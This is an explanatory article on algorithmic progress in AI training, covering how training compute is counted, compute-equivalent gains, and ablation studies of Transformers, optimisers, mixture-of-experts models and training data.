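# Algorithmic efficiency in AI training, and how far reasoning methods reduce training compute

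## What it means to need less training compute

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. It comes from better model designs, better training procedures and, in most estimates, better data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running collection from a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, groups all three as compute efficiency gains. Developers can also get a better model by using more computation to train it, and much of the work on this subject is an attempt to separate the effects of the two.

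In 2024 developers began to train language models to reason step by step before they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that this change was equivalent to a tenfold gain in pretraining compute, though the resulting models cost much more to run. The meaning of "equivalent" here depends on how one counts computation and on a curve that relates computation to performance.

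### The stages of training

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely.

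All training after that is post-training. It includes fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the change of 2024 as a second stage, reinforcement learning, added to an ordinary pretrained model. This stage teaches the model to write a chain of thought, intermediate text in which it works through the problem before giving a final answer.

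Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters no longer change, but every token the model generates still requires computation, and a chain of thought can contain many tokens.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in all stages of the final training run. Failed runs and experiments do not count. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

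The count itself is simple to derive. To process one token, a model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that the ratio of two holds roughly for many kinds of layer. This is the forward pass. In training a backward pass follows, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the organisation's model database, puts its cost at twice that of the forward pass. Two operations plus four make six:

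Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3.3 × 10¹³, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same rule gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a real case with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which matches the official example reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

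The same 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token, so a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first writes 19,500 tokens of reasoning, it uses 40 times as much compute, though the model itself is unchanged. Even that is a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. The two formulas together imply that a model must generate three times as many tokens as it trained on, here about 100 trillion, before its use takes as much compute as its training. That is a lot of text, but a popular product could plausibly generate it.

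The rules hold for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and for such a model Epoch AI counts only the active ones. The rules also leave out work that grows with the length of the text, so they understate the compute needed for very long chains of thought. The 6 × rule describes training on existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model also has to generate its attempts, which takes additional compute.

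A bigger difficulty is that many developers do not publish parameter or token counts. Analysts then estimate compute from the number of chips, the days of use, the chips' peak speed and a guess at utilisation, typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. When those figures are also missing, the uncertainty is large. Epoch AI gives its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example of a "speculative" entry, which means a 90 percent interval of about a factor of 31 in either direction. Any efficiency estimate based on such entries includes their error.

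### The curve from compute to performance

If a developer keeps the method fixed and raises training compute, performance improves along a fairly smooth curve. The standard measure in pretraining is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Lower is better. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula for it that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

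Loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grows. The 1.69 stays whatever the developer does, since it stands for the unpredictability of the text itself. For every compute budget C there is a best split between model size and data, and with that split the formula reduces to a curve in C alone:

Loss ≈ 1.69 + (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / C)^(1/6.5)

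At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP this gives about 1.83, and at ten times the compute about 1.79. The difference looks trivial, but the part of the loss that training can remove has fallen by about 30 percent, and it falls by the same proportion with every further factor of ten. (Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants on far smaller runs, so up here they illustrate the shape of the curve and should not count as a forecast.)

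Most users care about whether a model can solve problems rather than its loss. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score must fall between 0 and 100 percent, so Epoch AI fits it against compute with an S-shaped curve. In Amodei's stylised example of the steep middle part, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent.

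### A gain as a shift of the curve

With a better training method, a model needs less compute to reach each level of performance. On a chart with compute along the bottom, the whole curve moves to the left. In Amodei's example, an innovation worth a factor of two lowers the cost of a 40 percent score to $5 million and a 60 percent score to $50 million. He writes that every leading company regularly finds such innovations, often worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10.

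The size of the shift is called the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), a term that goes back to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's method, one first measures the performance of a model with training compute C that lacks the innovation, then that of a model with the same compute and the innovation. Next, one estimates the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to match the second result. The CEG is C′/C. Both methods have to use their compute as efficiently as possible, since otherwise the ratio would partly reflect the old method's waste rather than the innovation.

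Gundlach and colleagues write this ratio as a function of compute, so that the gain can vary with the budget. If the old method reaches some performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C / f(C), where f is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, if f is 10 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new method needs 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The developer can use that gain in two ways. The loss figures below come from the curve above, assuming the gain is tenfold at every budget.

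| | Compute spent (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.83 |
| New method, cheaper model | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.83 |
| New method, better model | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.79 |

Effective compute, the middle column, is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a fixed reference method. It is the amount of compute that someone still using the reference method would need for the same result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares it to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a FLOP in 2019 accomplished more than a FLOP in 2012. An effective compute figure is meaningful only relative to a reference method, just as an inflation-adjusted sum needs a base year.

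Amodei says that companies use the gain almost entirely to train better models. In his view, a more capable system is worth so much to them that they reinvest every saving, and total spending keeps rising. He offers no data for this, but he runs one of the companies. Needing less compute for the same result still matters to everyone else, because it determines how soon a laboratory with a tenth of the budget can repeat that result. A model trained with less compute also tends to be smaller. Under Hoffmann's formula, the best use of a tenfold smaller budget is a model with roughly a third of the parameters, which needs about a third as much compute to generate each token.

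The CEG leaves out running costs, so Davidson and colleagues list them separately. They report that prompting an ordinary model to think step by step, with no further training, had a CEG above 9 on many benchmarks but made inference about ten times as expensive. Because of that added expense, the gain is not equivalent to getting nine times more training compute for free. The same caution applies to models that developers have trained to reason at length.

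### When one number is enough

People usually quote a gain as a single multiplier, which is sound only under two conditions. First, the old and new curves must be parallel when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so that the horizontal distance between them is the same at every level of performance. Second, the measure of capability must be stable, so that equal performance means the same thing for both models and across the years.

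Parallelism can fail because some innovations help more at larger budgets, so the multiplier depends on where along the curve one measures it. If the old method levels off before reaching the new performance, the CEG is undefined. Stability can fail because a method may improve one measure but not another. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model with extra training to follow instructions, at more than 3,900 on instruction following, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks and nothing on many more, so no single figure is the true gain. Loss has a similar problem, because its value depends on the text used to measure it. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks saturate too quickly to track long trends and that developers can tune models to score well on them.

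### The first measurement

Researchers first used image recognition to measure how the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) wanted a measure of progress that was easier to interpret than a new record score. They note that a rise in accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 percent is far more impressive than one from 89 to 94, though both are five points. They applied to neural networks an idea that computer scientists had long used for sorting algorithms, which is to judge a method by how much work it needs to produce a given result.

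"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" used AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning, as its baseline. The paper's version of AlexNet reached 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counting a guess as right if the correct label was among the network's top five. Later designs were then trained, mostly from public code, to find how many operations each needed to reach the same accuracy. By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware getting cheaper at the original rate of Moore's law would have given a factor of 11. Most of EfficientNet-b0's gain came from needing fewer passes over the data, which reduced compute by a factor of 22, while using less compute per pass contributed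 a factor of 2.

The figure of 44 is less certain than it looks because it depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its creators had stopped there, the same calculation would have given 30. A smoother schedule for the size of the training steps often raised the measured efficiency of the later designs by a factor of two to four. The result did not depend on using AlexNet as the target, however. When Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of a stronger network, ResNet-50, the required compute halved every 17 months. In machine translation, they found that it fell faster, by a factor of 61 in three years. Later researchers applied the approach to language models, where Epoch AI finds estimates of several-fold savings per year with very wide error bars.

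Hernandez and Brown also gave an early definition of effective compute, which multiplies the growth in training compute by the gain in efficiency. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency had improved 25-fold by 2018, for a combined increase of 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of the work more speculative than the rest because it applies a gain measured in image recognition to systems that play Go or process language. They still suspected the figure was too low, since the method measures gains only after a capability exists and so leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible.

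Hernandez and Brown could offer only informed opinion on where the 44-fold gain came from. They credited, among other things, sparser connections, better scaling of network size and batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range. But they removed few of these components to measure their separate effects, and relied largely on the claims of the original papers. Batch normalisation had a reported gain of 14-fold, and GoogLeNet, whose designers named sparsity as their main inspiration, had a gain of 4.3-fold over AlexNet. Multiplied together, these two gains come to 60-fold, more than the whole improvement, although the 14-fold figure refers to a different accuracy target.

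## Changes to models and training recipes, and why their value depends on scale

Hernandez and Brown measured a total gain but could not tell how much each change to the networks had contributed. The totals are much larger for language models. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that figure with ablations, in which they put older components back into a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

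The changes tested on small models gave a combined efficiency gain of 7.9 times. Training models at a range of sizes showed that some changes are worth more as the compute budget rises. Extending those trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a large training run in 2023, raises the estimated gain to about 3,360 times (6,930 in the paper's first version). Most of that gain comes from two changes, the Transformer and a better split of compute between model size and data.

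### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Before 2017, many of the strongest language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-length list of numbers. Each new token changes the summary, so details from early in a long passage tend to fade.

The Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a separate representation of every token. Its attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones and combine information from the most relevant. During training the model can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits modern chips. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) argues that this overhead makes the Transformer impractical at low compute, and cites earlier work in which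 LSTMs were more efficient at small sizes.

The compute-equivalent gain counts only better performance for the same number of operations, so it excludes parallel processing, which performs the same operations sooner. Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, estimate the Transformer's gain from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The best earlier system for English to French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the basic Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a factor of about 23. A larger Transformer matched a group of older models working together with about 50 times less compute. The second comparison somewhat overstates the Transformer's advantage, because training several models and combining their answers takes a lot of compute for the improvement in score.

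### Smaller changes to the architecture

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They tuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each version, then compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

Among the architectural changes, moving the normalisation step produced the largest gain. The original Transformer normalised the signal after each layer had added its output, while modern ones normalise the input to each layer. This change improved training efficiency by a factor of 1.87. RMSNorm, a form of normalisation that skips one step of the calculation, improved it by a further factor of 1.09.

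Attention on its own ignores word order, so the model needs some encoding of position. The original design added a pattern of sine waves to each token. Rotary encoding instead rotates each vector that attention compares by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the result of the comparison depends on the distance between the two tokens. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.44 from rotary encoding, against 1.7 in the literature estimate of Sanderson and colleagues and 1.1 to 1.3 in a 2021 analysis by Biderman and colleagues. The gain probably depends on the length of the text, which may explain some of the differences, since Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens.

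Other changes had smaller effects. SwiGLU, a newer version of the simple nonlinear function inside each layer, gave a factor of 1.17. Schedules for lowering the learning rate during training differed by less than 5 percent.

To see how these gains combine, the researchers built a "retro" Transformer with four of the older components. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. With the change from LSTM to Transformer included, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the original because the surrounding parts don't fit it. Removing components one at a time therefore overstates how much each contributes. The same problem may explain why two reported gains in Hernandez and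 Brown's figures for images multiplied to more than the whole improvement.

### Optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent, moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. AdamW, the standard choice for most of the past decade, also tracks each parameter's recent gradients and uses them to adjust the size of its steps. In the ablations of Gundlach and colleagues, carefully tuned gradient descent needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW.

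Newer optimisers treat the weights of a layer as a matrix rather than a list of separate numbers. A raw update often changes the matrix mainly along a few directions. Muon evens out the update so that the weaker directions change as well, and SOAP has a similar effect but uses accumulated statistics about past gradients. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) explains that those statistics take much more memory than AdamW needs. Muon needs less memory than AdamW, but it has to work on whole matrices, which makes the work harder to divide among many chips.

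Some measured gains are large. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon reached any given loss with 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's FLOP, and that the advantage grew slightly with model size. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) puts the saving at a factor of 1.55 (interval 1.49 to 1.63), and at 2.01 for a variant, MuonMD. These runs used sparse models, and the compute figures count only active parameters.

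Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced many claims of a twofold speedup to comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had copied their settings from GPT-3, and for a model with 100 million parameters, a better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. When the group tuned eleven optimisers separately, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup from matrix-based methods fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

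If that decline continued, the new optimisers would be worth nothing to a leading developer. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that the decline comes from poor settings on the larger models, which are too expensive to tune thoroughly. They worked out how the learning rate and related settings should change as a model grows. With those rules, the matrix methods Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong. They also explain that the measurements are delicate because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in compute.

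The result also depends on the training data and on whether one measures tokens or running time. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) found that each token under Muon was worth 2.08 tokens under AdamW in one family of models and 1.41 in another, trained on different text. Measured by running time instead of tokens, the first family's factor fell from 2.08 to 1.01, though its Muon models then performed as if they were 22 percent larger.

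An optimizer's advantage also depends on batch size, the amount of data the model processes between updates. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares AdamW with a reference curve for Muon. The Muon curve reaches AdamW's loss with 56 percent of the compute at the smallest batch size compared, and with 8 percent at a batch size of 2 million. Most of the gap at 2 million is due to the large batch itself, since AdamW at that size needs over five times the compute of its own reference curve.

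For models of around a billion parameters, a fair estimate of the gain from Muon is a factor of about 1.1 to 2. The evidence conflicts on whether this gain shrinks with scale.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the Transformer's large layers with sets of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without using more operations per token, although all the parameters still have to fit in memory.

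Sanderson and colleagues estimate the training gain from mixture-of-experts at a factor of 7 to 11. The lower figure is the speed-up that Google's Switch Transformer showed over a dense model with the same number of operations per token. The higher figure is the ratio between the 30.8 million chip-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and the 2.8 million used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 with similar performance. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in much more than their experts, and the chips also differed.

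Gundlach and colleagues did not run their own tests of mixtures of experts. They put the gain at no more than 2, based on studies that compare sparse and dense models at equal training compute. In one of these, a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, sparse models nearly matched dense models trained with twice the compute. This lower figure is the better guide to a compute-equivalent gain, because that measure requires both methods to use their compute well. A dense model sized only to match a sparse model's operations per token may be far from the best dense model for the budget. The limit of 2 assumes a fixed number of experts. Newer recipes increase that number as the budget grows, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that the gain could then rise with scale.

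### Dividing compute between parameters and tokens

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate, and they trained a model, Chinchilla, to demonstrate it. Researchers now call this change Chinchilla rebalancing, and it requires no new architecture or code.

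Gundlach and colleagues calculate its value from Hoffmann's loss formula. They work out the split that Kaplan's rule recommends for a budget, put it into the formula, and ask how much compute a model with the best split would need for the same loss. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP their equations give these figures:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
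| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 2.12 |

With the Chinchilla split, 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP is enough to reach a loss of 2.22, so the gain is 3.7-fold. The smaller model also takes about one-ninth as much compute per token to run.

Kaplan's rule makes the model grow too fast, so the rule's error gets worse as the budget rises. By the same equations, the gain is about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and nearly 18 at 10²⁴. This is a simple example of a scale-dependent gain, which is one whose size changes with the amount of training compute. All these figures are based on treating Hoffmann's formula as exact, and nobody trained the Kaplan-style models in this comparison.

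### How the gain over the LSTM grows

The Transformer's gain also rises with scale, but here the evidence comes from training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers of up to about 29 million, in the modern and the retro version. For each design they took the best loss at every compute budget C and fitted a curve:

Modern Transformer: Loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

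Retro Transformer: Loss = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089

LSTM: Loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The exponents determine how fast each design improves with more compute. The two Transformers improve at almost the same rate and the LSTM more slowly. If one sets the LSTM's loss equal to the modern Transformer's and solves for the ratio of their budgets, the ratio grows as C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's budget. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The two curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, where the gain is 1. By 10¹⁵ it is about 6, and at 1.3 × 10²² about 3,600. (The rounded exponents printed above do not reproduce the published 3,360 exactly.)

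The paper divides the total into three parts:

352 (LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rebalancing) × 2.6 (the remaining changes) ≈ 3,360

Because the parts multiply, credit for the gain can be divided using their logarithms, which add. By this measure, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain, rebalancing for 16 percent and everything else for 12 percent. The first two depend on scale, so 88 percent of the gain is scale-dependent. The last part also varies somewhat with scale. The four changes between the retro and the modern Transformer gave a factor of 1.33 in the small models and 2.6 in the extrapolation, because the exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, differ slightly.

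A total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that the group wanted to explain. Multiplying the small-scale result of 7.9 by literature estimates of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens gives only about 76, which is 290 times too small. The total gets as close to 22,000 as it does only because the gain grows with compute. The paper suggests that the remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data and tokenisation, an error in the exponents, or many small innovations that nobody tested.

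### How far the extrapolation can bear weight

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI criticises the paper for extrapolating from such small experiments over five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM, because matching a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would take 3,360 times as much compute, or about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond anything the researchers trained. If the LSTM is given 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead and the Transformer only has to match it, the same curves yield a gain about a tenth as large.

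Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is fairer because the second method also changes the predicted losses in the region where the researchers have measurements. But even the narrower range includes 22,000, so the experiments cannot establish whether a gap remains to be explained. The Transformer and rebalancing made up most of the gain in all these variants.

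The statistical error in the fitted exponents is much smaller than 25 percent of their difference. A greater concern is that the LSTMs may not have been as good as they could have been. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and little time on LSTMs, and settings that suit a small network may be wrong for a large one. Settings also mattered for gradient descent, which seemed to train Transformers very poorly until someone tried small batches and high momentum. The MIT group did check one alternative, an LSTM with two layers, and it performed worse than the single-layer version at every size. Another reason for caution is that when Volkova and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each optimiser, very different sets of constants matched the same runs almost equally well. The problem should be milder for the MIT group's curves, which had two free constants rather than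 five, but comparing exponents over a narrow range of sizes is risky in general.

Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture affects the exponent. Hestness and colleagues found no difference in 2017 between LSTMs and another recurrent design, and Bansal and colleagues found little in 2022 among translation models, including a hybrid of LSTM and Transformer. Both measured improvement with more data rather than more compute. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that Transformers improved faster than LSTMs on speech. The direction of the MIT result is therefore plausible and has some independent support, but its size is a rough guess.

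The experiments also leave out changes to the training data and everything after pretraining. Epoch AI points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Gains from scaling up cannot explain this improvement, but better data probably can.

### A second experiment

Sanderson and colleagues asked whether algorithmic progress could continue if governments restricted access to advanced chips. They divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at high compute and may do harm at lower compute. To test this division, they trained small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 in two sizes, each for 50,000 steps. They counted how many steps a modified model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If it never reached that loss, they made the comparison at the modified model's best loss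 instead.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention shares stored data among parts of the attention mechanism, mostly to make the finished model faster. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The paper classes both as compute-dependent. They harmed the small model but did almost no harm to the larger one. FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation to move less data through the chip's memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes but did not reduce the number of operations, so its gain is about 1.

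The paper treats the last three changes as compute-independent because they gave a gain at both sizes or, in FlashAttention's case, at least saved time. But their combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model doubled in size, whereas a compute-independent gain should stay about the same. Two sizes are too few to show where the decline stops. The gain of 0.96 reported for sparse attention in the larger model also conflicts with the paper's own definition of gain. Sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.418 and the baseline with 3.542, so sparse attention must have passed the baseline's final loss before the last step, which should give a gain above 1.

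In these runs the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains, as the simple theory predicts. In the small model, the product was 3.65 and the measured gain was 3.48. Sanderson and colleagues added each change to a plain baseline, whereas the MIT group removed components from a finished modern design. If the mismatch between old and new parts inflates the gains measured one at a time, this difference in method would explain why only the MIT group found a large discrepancy.

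The experiment supports the idea that gains measured at one size do not carry over to another. It cannot support the paper's larger claim, that the most valuable innovations are compute-dependent, because it did not include the Transformer or mixtures of experts. Their multipliers come only from comparisons between published models.

### The choice of reference method

If a gain grows with compute, its rate of growth over time depends on the method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that share the same design but are each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, while their efficiency relative to dense Transformers stays constant because every model in the series has the same twofold advantage.

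In this example, nobody invents anything after the first model. The whole 63 percent comes from the gap between the two curves, which widens as the budget grows. With the exponents above, budget growth of about 3.5-fold a year is enough to produce it. Both rates are correct. The first describes how much compute a developer saves by not using LSTMs, which no leading developer would use today, and the second describes how much the method has improved since the first model in the series. A forecaster who wants to know what next year's models will gain over this year's method needs the second rate, which a long historical trend measured against an old baseline can badly overstate.

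For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012 could be as low as 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithms have helped the largest developers far more than small ones, and that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, would also slow algorithmic progress.

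They add that such limits would make new ideas harder to find, since a change that looks modest in a small test could be transformative in a large one. Josephson (2025) makes a similar case in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an Epoch AI newsletter article based on the Chicago study he co-wrote. He thinks companies with a lot of compute have an advantage in research because only they can test ideas at the scale where the best ones work. Tom Davidson, who led the paper that introduced the compute-equivalent gain, objects that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that what leading companies call a small experiment now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

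The MIT experiments themselves support Davidson on this point. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2017, and were enough to show that the Transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's. This took a series of cheap tests at increasing sizes, because a single test at one small size would have missed the difference. If the extrapolation from those tests is sound, researchers can detect at least some scale-dependent gains without a large budget, although they still need one to use them.

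## Better data and learning from stronger models

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect any gain from better data. Better data can save compute because a token of spam takes as much compute to train on as a token from a physics textbook. If half of a corpus does not help a model on some benchmark, a developer who removes that half can reach the same score with about half the compute.

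### Filtering and mixing

In 2019 developers still picked their sources by simple rules. OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text, consists of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. *From Data to Device* (2026), which introduces a small German language model, describes how developers have since moved from listing good sources to scoring web crawls, which are automatic copies of much of the public web, on a large scale. Software extracts the text and removes near-duplicates, then a classifier grades each page and keeps those that look coherent, factual or educational. Some developers train the classifier to predict which pages will improve a model's performance.

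Mixing means deciding how much of each kind of text to include. *From Data to Device* cites evidence that adding code helps models with mathematics and structured-output tasks. A mix that suits one test can therefore suit another poorly.

Strict filtering also leaves less text. The 100-billion-parameter model in the first section trained on 33 trillion tokens. If a strict filter left only 1 trillion, the developer would have to train on each token 33 times, and a model learns less from each repetition. The best filter for a small model can therefore be too strict for a large one.

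### Rewriting and synthetic text

When good text is scarce, developers can have a language model rewrite the text they have, which can work better than repeating it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on a fact in the same words even 100 times often could not answer questions about it, but could when the training text stated the fact in varied forms.

*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* describes how Nvidia used a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages for its Nemotron-CC corpus. The model turned low-quality pages into cleaner, Wikipedia-style prose, and high-quality pages into denser material such as questions with answers. The post also reports that in another project, BeyondWeb, rewriting good pages worked better than rewriting poor ones, even when the poor ones contained more new information.

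Rewriting text also takes compute. Suppose a model with 12 billion parameters rewrites text to train one with 8 billion. Reading one token of the original and writing one token of the new version takes 4 × 12 billion, or 48 billion, operations. Training the smaller model on the new token takes 6 × 8 billion, also 48 billion. Rewriting therefore doubles the total compute, although a developer who reuses the text for many models can spread the extra compute across them. Compute figures for the final training run don't include the rewriting.

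Developers also generate synthetic text from scratch, such as exercises with worked solutions. However, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that models often learn less from AI-generated text than from human text, and that with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human writing.

### Why losses on different texts cannot be compared

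Some texts are easier to predict than others. A model trained on a corpus full of copied legal notices would reach a very low loss but learn little. Training cannot reduce the loss below a certain floor, which also differs between corpora. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates of this floor ranging from 1.68 to 2.01.

Those differences are large compared with the effect of compute. On Hoffmann's curve, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is only 0.14 above the floor, and the estimates of the floor differ by more than twice that. Some of the spread comes from the fitting, since a reanalysis of Hoffmann's data gave a floor of 1.8. A developer who switched corpora could see the loss rise even as the model got better at the tasks users care about.

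Testing both models on the same third text removes part of the problem, but it favours the model whose training text is more like the test. A lower loss may also come from the wrong skill. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that a model can often guess a word from its usual neighbours without using the passage that contains the answer.

For these reasons, researchers who compare datasets mostly use benchmarks. The historical estimate of a 22,000-fold gain was based on loss instead, so it could easily miss gains from data that improves answers more than prediction of the test text. Its source, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), also acknowledges that the method cannot tell better data from algorithms that make better use of the same data.

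### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han separated the effects of data and model recipes in "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data" (September 2026). Gundlach and colleagues cite the paper as a sign that newer datasets could matter more than older ones did. Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To plot performance against compute, they used five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and at least three runs with different random seeds.

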